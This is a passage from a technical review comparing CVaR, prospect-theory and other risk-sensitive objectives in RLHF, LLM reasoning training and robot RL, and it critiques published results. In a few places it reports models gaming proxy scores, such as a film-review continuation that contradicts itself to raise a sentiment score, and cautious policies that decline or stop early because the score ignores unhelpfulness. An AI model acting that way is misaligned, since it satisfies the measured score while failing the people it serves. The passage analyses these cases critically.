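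A limit on average cost can allow severe outputs. Suppose the limit is 0, and a chatbot's responses have a cost of −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%. The average is −0.49, so the chatbot passes, even though the CVaR of its cost at α = 0.01 is 50.

### Training on the lowest-scoring completions

Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to RLHF by training on the lowest-scoring completions in each batch, which contains one completion per prompt. Like Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR, the method starts by training on the whole batch and then reduces the share it uses.

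For example, a run of 100 updates with batches of 64 and a target α of 0.4 could use all 64 completions for the first 30 updates. The number would then fall steadily to 47 at update 60 and 26 at update 95, and stay at 26 until the end. About 78% of the completions would count over the whole run, so this schedule is much milder than training at α = 0.4 throughout.

The update also differs from the CVaR policy gradient, which only makes tail completions less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues run PPO on the selected completions, with a critic that predicts the return. A completion whose return exceeds the prediction becomes more likely, even though it is in the tail. If difficult prompts account for most of the tail, this training amounts to ordinary RLHF on those prompts.

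They tested the method on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, using three random seeds. One task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and two were to continue online text without toxicity. The scores below are averages over the worst prompts, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Task | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
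| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation between seeds, but the film-review gain is less certain. A single run on GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, improved the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

The tail in this test is a set of hard prompts, and the score is the model's average on them. An improvement therefore shows that the model handles hard prompts better on average, but not how bad the worst of a thousand responses to an ordinary prompt would be.

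Chaudhary and colleagues also report better average results than standard RLHF across all prompts, which is surprising because standard RLHF is the method that trains for average reward. Standard RLHF may not have finished learning, or the risk-averse model may have drifted further from its starting point, which the test scores don't penalize. A comparison of two of their settings gives some support to the second explanation. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average film-review score from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity on a fixed set of real positive reviews from 46.3 to 48.6, meaning the model gave those reviews lower probability.

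### One policy for many tail fractions

A policy trained at one α can't be adjusted to be more cautious for a medical question and less cautious for a short story. Liu and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes α as an input. During training, they pick an α for each prompt from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, sample 32 responses, and find the tail with the learned threshold described earlier.

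The value of α changes the model's attention layers, which control how the words in a text affect one another. A small network blends five sets of small weight changes in proportions that depend on α. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to training time. Writing the desired α into the prompt worked less well, even with training.

The main tests used Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, with five random seeds. They covered the film-review task, RealToxicityPrompts, and safety prompts from Safe-RLHF, with responses to the safety prompts scored for harmlessness. For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst α share, then averaged the results over all prompts.

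As a comparison, they trained separate policies at fixed values of α with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. In every column, higher is better:

| Trained at α | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 | −0.126 | −0.082 |
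| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.174 | −0.083 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 | −0.238 | −0.084 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On the safety task, the policy trained at α = 0.1 does better than the one trained at 0.9 both in the tail and near the average. On film reviews, it does better in the tail but worse near the average, where it scores 0.79 against 0.89. That difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviations across five seeds are about 0.25.

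The tasks may differ partly because a model can avoid most harmful responses by declining to answer, and a score that measures only harmlessness doesn't penalise unhelpfulness. The trade-off may therefore exist without showing in the score. Sentiment has no equally simple remedy, as bland praise may raise the scores of the worst reviews but score lower than enthusiasm on most others. Extra drift could also have helped the cautious policy on the safety task, because these scores omit the drift penalty too.

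Splitting the scores into bands shows a trade-off on the safety task as well. The worst 20% of 64 responses is 13 responses, and the worst 80% is 52, so the two averages determine the average of the 39 in between. For the policy trained at 0.9, it is

$$\frac{52\times 8.74-13\times 5.57}{39}\approx 9.80$$

The policy trained at 0.1 scores 9.36 on this band. It loses 0.44 points there but gains 2.91 in the worst fifth, so its overall score is higher.

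For film reviews, the same calculation gives an average score of 1.09 for the middle 39 responses from the policy trained at 0.9. The score is the probability of positive sentiment, so it can't exceed 1, and rounding is too small to explain the excess. Either some of the figures are wrong or Liu and colleagues didn't calculate them the way they describe.

The tests on larger models raise further doubts. For the untrained model, the prompted model and all the fixed-α policies, every Pythia-2.8B score equals the Pythia-70M score plus a constant (0.05 on safety, 0.01 on reviews and 0.005 on toxicity). Separately trained models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The corresponding safety scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are all 0.11 to 0.13 above those for Pythia-70M, even though Llama is a modern chat model and Pythia-70M is a tiny model with no safety training. These results shouldn't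 count as replications at larger scale, and the trade-off in the table is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

With the same reservation, the single policy performed nearly as well as policies trained separately for each α. At α = 0.2, a value not used in its training, it scored 8.54 on safety, compared with 8.58 for a policy trained at 0.2. The best of the five fixed policies scored 8.48. All the differences are well within the standard deviations of about 0.2.

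A simpler alternative, which blends the word probabilities of two fixed policies, scored only 7.20. Liu and colleagues explain that blending can't recover a response that is unlikely under both policies. For example, if a cautious policy and a bold one each give a balanced answer a 1% chance, an equal blend raises that chance only to about 5%.

They also prove that the policy's shortfall at an α between the training values is at most the largest shortfall at those values plus a term proportional to the spacing between them. The proof doesn't limit the shortfall at the training values, and the spacing term grows as the smallest α approaches zero.

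### How many responses per prompt?

A separate tail for each prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' method, needs many more samples than Chaudhary and colleagues' tail across a batch:

| α | Responses for a 95% chance of at least one from the tail | Responses for ten from the tail on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 10,000 |

With 32 responses, a tail at α = 0.1 contains about three. At α = 0.01, the worst of 64 responses would have to represent the whole tail. That response falls at about the 1.5th percentile on average, whereas responses in the true worst 1% average the 0.5th. Sampling 32 or 64 responses is therefore adequate for the values of α that Liu and colleagues tested, but not for one-in-a-thousand failures.

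Their learned threshold reduces the number of responses needed in training because it combines information from many prompts. A batch of eight prompts with 32 responses each contains about 26 tail responses at α = 0.1, and all of them help train the model. But the network may estimate the threshold poorly for an unusual prompt, and the model still can't learn to avoid a rare response until one appears in the sample.

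Taking the tail across prompts requires fewer responses per prompt. With one response to each of 256 prompts, the tail also contains about 26 responses, and the batch covers 32 times as many prompts. But responses to hard prompts can fill the tail, and a rare bad response to an ordinary prompt then counts only if it scores lower than the usual responses to the hard ones.

The distinction also complicates the table of fixed-α policies, which Liu and colleagues trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' official code. If that code follows the published algorithm, Liu and colleagues trained the policies on a tail across prompts but tested them on tails within prompts. Their comparison is the nearest thing here to an outside test of risk-averse RLHF, but it can't confirm the gain over standard RLHF because it includes no policy trained at α = 1.

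### Mathematics and code with pass/fail rewards

CVaR on a single pass/fail reward never adds risk aversion (see the formula for pass/fail rewards above). *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding up the scores on a bundle of five questions. The total ranges from 0 to 5, so it can be low without being zero.

Their objective gives a weight of 1.5 to the worst 20% of bundles, 1 to the next 60% and 0 to the best 20%. These weights fall from worst to best, so this is a spectral risk measure, and a mild one. If the thresholds between the bands are scores of 2 and 4, the policy gradient multiplies each answer in a bundle by the following amount:

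| Bundle score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the update | −5 | −3.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

One more correct answer improves the weight by 1.5 in a poor bundle, by 1 in a middling one, and by 0 when the other four answers are already right. Training therefore concentrates on bundles of questions that are hard for the model.

Ren and colleagues say that bundling also provides a signal on questions that the model always gets wrong. With GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard method that compares each answer with other answers to the same question, the model learns nothing from these questions. Bundling can give a wrong answer a nonzero weight, but that weight depends only on the other four questions, so the updates cancel out on average. The added random variation might help the model try something new, but it gives no information about which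 wrong answer is closer to being right.

Ren and colleagues also argue that RiskPO preserves entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are. Entropy falls when training rewards answers that the model already considers likely. They found that their starting model was confident on easy questions, where it was usually right, and also on the hardest ones, where it was usually wrong. They prove that, under this pattern, ignoring the best bundles and giving more weight to the worst keeps entropy higher than training on the average does. In their runs, entropy collapsed early under GRPO but stayed substantially higher under RiskPO.

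They compared RiskPO with GRPO and with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The figures are percentages solved at the first attempt:

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIME competition sets | 20.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Four other hard mathematics sets | 50.6 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 54.3 | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
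| Geometry3K (problems with diagrams) | 53.7 | 54.3 | 54.5 |

RiskPO ranks first in every comparison, but often narrowly. On the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, it leads DAPO by a total of three problems. Those three problems account for 60% of its lead in the average over all six hard sets. Ren and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and do not report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

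RiskPO's ablations suggest that bundling questions matters at least as much as the risk measure. On MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, RiskPO averaged 68.25% with bundles of five questions and 65.80% with single questions, which is below GRPO's 66.55%. Removing the extra weight on the worst bundles, while still ignoring the best, lowered the average score only to 67.20%. None of the ablations combines bundling with ordinary training on the average reward, so the gain from risk aversion alone is unclear.

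A version that favoured the best bundles of questions improved faster for the first 50 steps, but reached 54% on MATH, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version. This is compatible with the exponential risk-seeking objective's improvement in pass@k on mathematical problems, because the two risk-seeking objectives rank different things. Favouring the best of several answers to one question gives hard questions more weight, since correct answers to them are rare. Favouring the worst bundles also gives hard questions more weight, whereas favouring the best bundles directs training towards questions that the model can already answer.

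### Preference pairs and safety limits

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds risk aversion to Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of responses. The method uses a nested risk measure, which is reapplied at each step of the text, because a Bellman equation then still holds.

Preference data fit this choice badly because people compare finished responses, while nested risk also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. In the earlier example with two roads, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 was −5. If a single draw at the end produced the same losses with the same overall probabilities, nested CVaR would be −6. Someone who saw only the final results couldn't tell the two cases apart. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs a similar example, in which two policies have the same reward distribution, and so get the same human preferences, but have different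 nested CVaRs.

Another approach keeps average helpfulness as the goal and applies the risk measure to the safety limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* requires the new model's harm scores to be no higher than a reference model's at every rank, from the least harmful response to the most harmful. If this holds exactly, every rank-weighted average of the scores is also no higher, so the designer doesn't have to choose an α. But the limit is relative, so if the reference model gives a disastrous answer once in a thousand responses, the new model may too. In practice, training uses a smooth approximation to this requirement, and the designer can give chosen ranks extra weight to be more cautious about the tail.

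*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different risk, that a model seems to meet the cost limit only because the sample was lucky. Its method trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a statistical safety test on the finished model. In the paper's own tests on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. But if the limit applies to the average cost, the chatbot with a cost of 50 in 1% of its responses would still pass, whatever the test's confidence level.

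Developers can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. Liu and colleagues describe Prompt Risk Control, a 2024 framework by Zollo and colleagues that calculates statistical upper bounds on risk measures, including CVaR, and uses them to choose among candidate prompts. These bounds need many samples to be tight. Even if 3,000 sampled responses contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000, and that limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

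### The tail of the score

All of these methods use a score to identify the tail, and the score can be wrong there. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 1.1% of all responses, and only about 8% of those would be harmful. Training on the worst 1% by this score would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text that resembles harmful text. It would do nothing about the harmful responses the classifier missed, because their scores would keep them out of that 1%.

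The drift penalty can also distort the tail. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to $G$, which includes the penalty, so a harmless response can fall into the tail because training has made it much more likely. With β = 0.05, a log ratio of 40 lowers $G$ by 2 points.

An example from Chaudhary and colleagues shows how a risk-averse model can improve its tail score. The prompt is the start of a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid. The model continues by calling the acting fantastic and praising the film, and the sentiment score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69 for the continuation. This is a success by the classifier's score, but most readers would see a review that contradicts itself. Perplexity on real reviews wouldn't reveal the problem, because it isn't computed on the model's own text.

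Liu and colleagues also used Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter language model, to rate responses for safety. On the safety prompts, it never rated the untrained model above their risk-conditioned policy, which suggests the training gain doesn't depend entirely on one classifier. However, the comparison again leaves out a policy trained on the average, so it doesn't show that focusing on the tail produced the gain.

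People should probably score a set of responses to each prompt, and the measure should be the average of the worst scores. They would have to rate the whole set, because if they rated only the responses that a classifier had already placed among the worst, they would never see the ones it had missed.

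## What have direct comparisons found?

Few studies have trained the same model on both kinds of objective, and the ones described here date from 2018 to 2022. Only two of them compare CVaR with a weighting that really does emphasise both tails. One is a robot-navigation experiment and the other is a small regression problem. In both, CVaR did best on the worst cases and clearly worse on the rest. Neither contained a rare large gain, so neither tested the extra weight on the good tail, which is the main difference between the two objectives. (Lepel and Barakat's gridworld did contain one, but they trained no CVaR agent on it. The language-model policies trained at fixed values of α differed only in their tail fraction.)

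### A robot in a crowd

Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, trained a simulated robot to cross a space full of pedestrians who couldn't see it. They first trained a neural network on the average reward with PPO. They then froze everything except the last layer, reset that layer to random values and retrained it separately for the average reward, for cumulative prospect theory (CPT) and for CVaR at α = 0.25. Each version had 1,500 updates and then 5,000 test runs with ten pedestrians:

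| Retrained on | Mean reward | 1% quantile | Reached the goal | Distance covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% | 4.4 m | 8.6 s |
| Average | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% | 6.2 m | 10.3 s |
| CPT | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% | 6.6 m | 11.5 s |

The CPT agent looks like the best of the three, but some of its advantage over the agent trained to maximise average reward reflects how well each training run went. The CPT agent reached the goal most often, and its bad runs were less bad than those of the average-trained agent. It also had a higher average reward, which couldn't happen if both had been trained to the optimum, so the average-trained agent must have stopped short.

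Training results probably vary from run to run, because the retraining adjusted about 17,000 weights with the noisy random-direction method described earlier. The small standard errors on the mean rewards (0.002 to 0.003) show that these three networks differ, but they cover only the test runs. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a second CPT agent might have done worse than a second average-trained one.

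The CPT agent also had a different reward in effect. If $f$ is the fraction of the 10-metre route that the robot covers and $T$ is the time in seconds, the reward for a run is $f-0.02\,T$. Markowitz, Chau and Wang set the reference point by hand at $0.5-0.3f$, so that CPT wouldn't reward the robot for running into a pedestrian quickly. The gain or loss relative to that point is

$$(f-0.02\,T)-(0.5-0.3f)=1.3f-0.02\,T-0.5$$

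Even before the value and weighting functions are applied, progress counts 30% more relative to time for the CPT agent than for the other two agents. This alone would encourage the CPT agent to take longer and get further, as it did. Markowitz, Chau and Wang attribute its behaviour mainly to the value function and say that the probability weighting may have played a small role.

The CVaR agent failed to reach the goal in 97% of runs, even though the method is meant to avoid bad outcomes. This may be because the reward has no penalty for hitting a pedestrian, and a collision just ends the run. A robot that dashes 2 metres forward and collides after 2 seconds earns 0.16, while one that spends 20 seconds dodging people before colliding at the same spot earns −0.20. The worst outcomes under this reward are long runs that make little progress, and the CVaR agent had the shortest runs of the three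 agents.

A harder test, with 11 to 15 pedestrians, partly supports this reading. The 1% quantile improved from −0.172 to −0.066 for the average-trained agent and from −0.029 to −0.020 for the CVaR agent, presumably because a denser crowd ended the bad runs sooner. For the CPT agent it fell from −0.085 to −0.123. In the bad tail, the CPT agent therefore went from better than the average-trained agent to worse, although it still had the higher mean reward (0.375 against 0.358) and reached the goal more often (24.0% against 18.8%).

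It isn't clear that CVaR training achieved even its own goal, because the paper reports the 1% quantile but not the average of the worst 25% of runs, which that agent was trained to raise. Training may have stalled, as it did in Greenberg and colleagues' maze, or it may have successfully optimized a badly chosen reward. The 2.8% success rate is only weak evidence against CVaR, but it is a warning about rewards that leave out the harm people care about.

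### A minority group in the tail

Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar used artificial data to compare CVaR with human risk, their objective that weights losses by an inverse-S curve. Each example has five normally distributed features, and the response is their sum plus a little noise. In the 5% of examples where the first feature is above 1.645, that feature counts double. A linear model has only one slope for that feature, so it can't fit both groups.

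CVaR with a small α had the lowest loss on the minority and the highest on the majority, with human risk between CVaR and average training. The paper shows this as curves, but the problem is simple enough to solve directly. With unlimited data and no noise, the best models are:

| Objective | Slope on the first feature | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.086 |
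| Human risk (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

(The right slope is 1 for the majority and 2 for the minority, and the loss is half the squared error.)

Human risk achieves about half of CVaR's improvement for the minority and raises average loss by only about a fifth as much. That is a reasonable compromise, but the extra weight on the best outcomes contributes almost nothing to it, because easy examples barely affect the gradient. Since the models differ only in one slope, the right mixture of CVaR and average loss would also give a slope of 1.35, and so exactly the same model.

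The data were also constructed so that the minority falls in the tail. One reviewer of Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's paper asked why avoiding drastic losses should help minority groups in particular. Here it helps because a linear model fits the minority worst, which needn't be true of real data. Another reviewer asked whether the extra weight on good outcomes was necessary, suggested adding CVaR to the experiments, and worried that a model might become less fair by improving its best results at the expense of its worst.

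The published paper includes CVaR only on the artificial data. Its two experiments on real data compare human risk with average training. On the COMPAS reoffending data, human risk made the worst-subgroup error rates more similar across attributes but had a higher error rate.

The other experiment trained a network to predict gender from photographs of faces and compared its predictions for white people and for everyone else. The parity gap, the difference between the two groups in how often the model gives a particular label, was 0.0825 with human risk and 0.0881 with average training. Each gap had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across ten random seeds, so the two differ by about 0.6 standard errors. Accuracy was 87.5% with human risk and 87.7% with average training.

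Training with human risk did better than training with average loss on five of the six fairness measures, but some of those measures overlap, which makes the result less convincing. Two of the five are the same number with opposite signs, and two others express the parity gap as a difference and as a ratio. The conference's meta-reviewer called Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar's paper borderline and described the effects in its figures as small and noisy.

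### Ranking finished models

A designer can also use these objectives to choose among existing models. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) applies several of them to five image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy, about 69% to 70%. ResNet-18 has the lowest average loss (1.247), and GoogLeNet has the third lowest (1.283). GoogLeNet has the lowest human risk with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 (1.336), and ResNet-18 has the third lowest (1.382). ResNet-18 ranks first again when a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The shape of the weighting curve can therefore change which model a designer picks, though the gaps between the leading models are small.

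The same table lists a CVaR for each model, defined as the average of the largest 5% of losses. These figures can't be right, because each one equals the model's average loss divided by 0.95, apart from rounding. That would be the average of the worst *95%* of losses if the easiest 5% had almost no loss. Ranking the models by these figures is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss, and doesn't show how they compare in the tail.

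The paper also trains networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using the average, two levels of CVaR and human risk. It scores the average-trained network on all four objectives, but each of the others only on the objective it was trained on. These results confirm that the optimisation method works, but they don't show whether a network trained on human risk has a better or worse tail than one trained on CVaR. A smaller example in the paper, with two classes of points on a plane, shows a drawback of tail training. The classifier trained on CVaR at α = 0.05 predicted close to 0.5 everywhere, while the average-trained classifier's predictions covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

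### A weighting curve applied backwards

Two well-known reinforcement-learning studies tested CVaR, prospect weighting and several other distortions in the same system, but in both, the prospect weighting reduced the weight on the tails instead of increasing it. This limits what otherwise seems a much better comparison.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes a level τ between 0 and 1 and predicts that quantile of the future reward for each action. Averaging the predictions over levels drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 gives the expected reward, and drawing levels only from 0 to α gives CVaR. For any other distortion, levels must be drawn in proportion to the slope of the weighting function at each level, a rule that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also gives. Passing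 a uniform random number through the inverse of the weighting function produces levels with this distribution.

Dabney and colleagues passed it through the 1992 curve itself. The curve is flat in the middle, so a wide range of random numbers ends up near the middle quantiles, and few reach the ends. With their parameter of 0.71, the percentages of the total weight are:

| Weighting | Worst 5% | Middle 90% | Best 5% |
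|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Prospect weighting | 11 | 75 | 14 |
| The version in the experiments | 1.6 | 97 | 1.0 |

Dabney and colleagues note that this setting reduces the influence of the tails. Their CVaR and Wang distortions work as intended because they wrote those formulas for the random number from the start. But citing the study as a test of prospect theory gets the result backwards, because it tested something close to a trimmed average.

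The experiment covered six Atari games and reported scores as ordinary averages. The two risk-averse settings clearly beat risk-neutral training on Asterix and Assault, though the more cautious one, CVaR at α = 0.1, did somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking Wang distortion did clearly worse than risk-neutral training on three of the six games, and the backwards prospect curve did about the same as risk-neutral training. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may raise the average score by acting as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which in many games also earns more points, but they leave the question open.

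The distortion affected both the agent's actions and the values it learned from. It also applied again at every step, so the "CVaR" agent, like the one in Moghimi and Ku's trading task, wasn't maximising the CVaR of its total reward.

Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, used the same distortions, including the backwards curve, on robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. They trained the real-world policies on about 560,000 recorded episodes and tested each with 210 grasps. In simulation they trained each policy five times:

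| Objective | Real grasps that succeeded | Simulated grasps that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wang transform, λ = 0.75 | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Dual power distortion, ν = 3 | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| Average | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Wang transform, risk-seeking | 78.1% | 89.8% |
| 1992 curve, applied backwards | 75.7% | 92.8% |

The table puts CVaR nearly ten points ahead of prospect weighting, but the weighting tested mostly ignores both tails, and in simulation it did exactly as well as training on the average. The advantage of risk-averse training is also less certain than the real-world column suggests. CVaR led average training by seven grasps out of 210, which is less than one standard error, and the Wang transform led by 12, which is about 1.6 standard errors. The simulations give better support because all the risk-averse objectives again came out ahead, although CVaR's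 lead was little more than the standard deviation across runs.

More caution wasn't always better. In simulation, CVaR at α = 0.25 fluctuated during training because the policy tended towards stopping immediately, which carried no penalty. On the real robots, the cautious policies sometimes kept looking for an ideal grip on a paper cup sleeve and never tried to pick it up. When the CVaR policy had gripped an object badly, however, it deliberately dropped the object and tried again.

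The robots' gripper fingers sometimes broke in hard collisions with the bin. The three risk-averse policies broke one finger between them, three risk-neutral policies broke eight, and the risk-seeking policy broke four. Bodnar and colleagues say these numbers are too small to be statistically significant. The reward did not account for broken fingers, but hard contact probably went with failed or slow grasps, so avoiding low scores also meant avoiding damage. In the crowd simulation, a quick collision scored better than a slow failure, and avoiding low scores led to more collisions.

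### Mild pessimism in Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach targets, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained agents there on the average reward, on CPT, and on pessimistic and optimistic Wang transforms. They didn't train one on CVaR. Each hazard cost the agent a fixed number of points. The results below are for three tasks with five training runs each, and show the average reward and the CPT value that each kind of agent achieved:

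| Trained on | Goal: average | Goal: CPT | Button: average | Button: CPT | Push: average | Push: CPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.6 | 3.7 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| CPT | 15.2 | 3.3 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Optimistic Wang | 11.0 | −0.3 | 8.7 | −2.6 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Pessimistic Wang | 17.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

Training on CPT was no better or worse than training on the average, given the variation between runs. The pessimistic agent had the best average, ahead of the agent trained on the average, and the best CPT value, ahead of the agent trained on CPT. It also beat the optimistic agent on the optimistic measure, by 20.2 to 14.0 on the goal task. It could not have beaten the others on their own measures if every agent had fully maximised its own objective. The table therefore shows which weighting helps an agent learn, not which objective describes the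 behaviour a designer should want.

The update rule is one reason that the agents didn't maximise their objectives. It multiplies each episode's ordinary policy-gradient update by the slope of the weighting function at that episode's rank. Lepel and Barakat derived the correct score, which adds up the slopes over all the rewards below the episode's own. The two agree in general only when the slope is constant, which is ordinary training on the average. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues argue that the two agree on average because one episode's reward is independent of another episode's actions. But their formula pairs two episodes only when their rewards are in a certain order, which makes the episodes dependent. Tamar and colleagues had warned of a similar error for CVaR. The rule makes an agent learn more from some episodes than from others, which may be useful even though it isn't the gradient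 of the stated objective.

The paper gives a reference point of 10 for CPT, but average rewards on the push task were between 3.2 and 9.3. With that reference point, most episodes would count as losses, which are multiplied by 2.25, and agents with averages near 4 should have strongly negative CPT values. The table lists values close to 1 for them, so it must have used some other reference point, and it isn't clear which reference point the agents trained with.

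The advantage of pessimism itself seems reliable. Across all six tasks in the study, a pessimistic weighting gave a higher total reward and fewer hazard events than two standard methods, PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which also limits the size of each update). The same strength of pessimism worked on five tasks, and the sixth needed half as much. On the task where Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues varied the strength, rewards were similar over a fairly wide range and fell only when the agent gave too little weight to its good episodes.

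They offer two explanations. One is that extra weight on bad episodes pushes the agent away from its current behaviour, which keeps its behaviour varied for longer and makes it less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy. The other is that the extra weight keeps training focused on whatever the agent currently does worst, which changes as the agent improves. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because FOCOPS, another method in their tests, kept behaviour more varied and still earned less.

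Together with the Atari and grasping results, this is fair evidence that mild risk aversion can raise average performance, at least in simulated control tasks and some games. The same studies provide much less evidence about prospect weighting. Two of them reversed the weighting. In Safety Gym, it nearly tied with average training, but the update rule and the uncertain reference point make that result hard to interpret.

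## Which experiments would decide between them?

Directly comparing an agent trained on cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with one trained on CVaR can't show which part of the objective caused a difference in behavior, because the two objectives differ in four ways. CPT puts less weight on the worst outcomes than CVaR does, puts more weight on the best, and adds a value function and a reference point.

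The parts can also work against each other. Suppose an agent chooses between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble that pays 200 with a small probability and 8 otherwise. An agent that maximises the average takes the gamble if the chance of 200 is above 1.04%. Under the polynomial weighting with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a chance of 0.44% is enough. Adding the 1992 value function with a reference point of 10 raises the required chance to 1.7%. An experimenter who tested only the complete theory would find the agent less attracted to rare gains than one that maximises the average, even though the weighting function favours such gains.

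### Changing one part at a time

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues use an objective that keeps the value function and the weighting separate. It is the quantile formula for distortion objectives, with a value function $v$ applied to the reward $Q(u)$ at each rank:

$$\int_0^1 v\big(Q(u)\big)\,w'(u)\,du$$

Using a linear value function $v$ isolates the effect of the probability weighting $w$, and using a linear $w$ isolates the effect of $v$. In the paper's experiments, only the CPT agents had a curved value function, and their weighting also differed from the other agents', so the results don't separate the two effects.

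A factorial design would train agents on every combination of weighting and value function. Four weightings are enough: flat, extra weight on the worst outcomes, extra weight on the best, and extra weight on both. Three value functions are needed: a straight line, the 1992 curve with a low reference point, and the same curve with a reference point near the typical outcome. That makes 12 combinations. The straight line needs only one reference point, because moving that point changes every outcome's value by the same amount.

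This separation requires a single weighting curve. The 1992 model uses separate curves for gains and losses, so moving its reference point also changes the weights. In Lepel and Barakat's notation, a single curve $g$ gives $w_-(p)=g(p)$ and $w_+(p)=1-g(1-p)$, where $g(u)$ is the total weight on the worst share $u$ of outcomes. The polynomial with a = 0.5 is symmetric, so $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the same function.

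Training every combination uses the runs efficiently. With 20 runs of each, researchers can estimate the effect of upper-tail weight by comparing 120 runs with 120 others, which gives a standard error about 2.4 times smaller than comparing 20 with 20. They should also examine each combination separately, since the value function can reverse the effect of the weighting, as it did with the chance of 200.

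### A pair matched on the worst tenth

The most informative single comparison is between two objectives that treat the bad tail alike. The polynomial puts 20.1% of its weight on the worst tenth of outcomes. A mixture with a share λ of CVaR at α = 0.10 and the rest on the average puts $0.1+0.9\lambda$ there, so the two match at λ = 0.112:

| Share of weight | Worst tenth | Second-worst tenth | Middle 60% | Second-best tenth | Best tenth |
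|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 20.1% | 13.4% | 33.1% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 11.2% CVaR, 88.8% average | 20.1% | 8.9% | 53.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The mixture and the polynomial differ most in the best tenth of outcomes. They also differ slightly within the worst tenth, where the mixture spreads its weight evenly and the polynomial gives more weight to the worst outcomes. The worst 1% gets 2.0% of the weight under the mixture and 2.4% under the polynomial. To match the polynomial exactly in the worst tenth, a weighting would copy its weights there and give every other outcome a weight of 0.888. This weighting, called "lower tail only" below, is still a spectral risk measure. The "upper tail only" weighting uses the polynomial's weights in the best tenth and 0.888 elsewhere.

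Two simple choices can show which parts an agent has. In one, the alternative to a certain 10 is the gamble on 200. In the other, it is a gamble that pays 12 but sometimes −20. An experimenter varies the chance of the rare outcome and records where the agent switches:

| Objective | Takes the first gamble if the chance of 200 is above | Refuses the second gamble if the chance of −20 is above |
|---|---|---|
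| Average | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 90% | 0.6% |
| 11.2% CVaR, 88.8% average | 1.2% | 3.1% |
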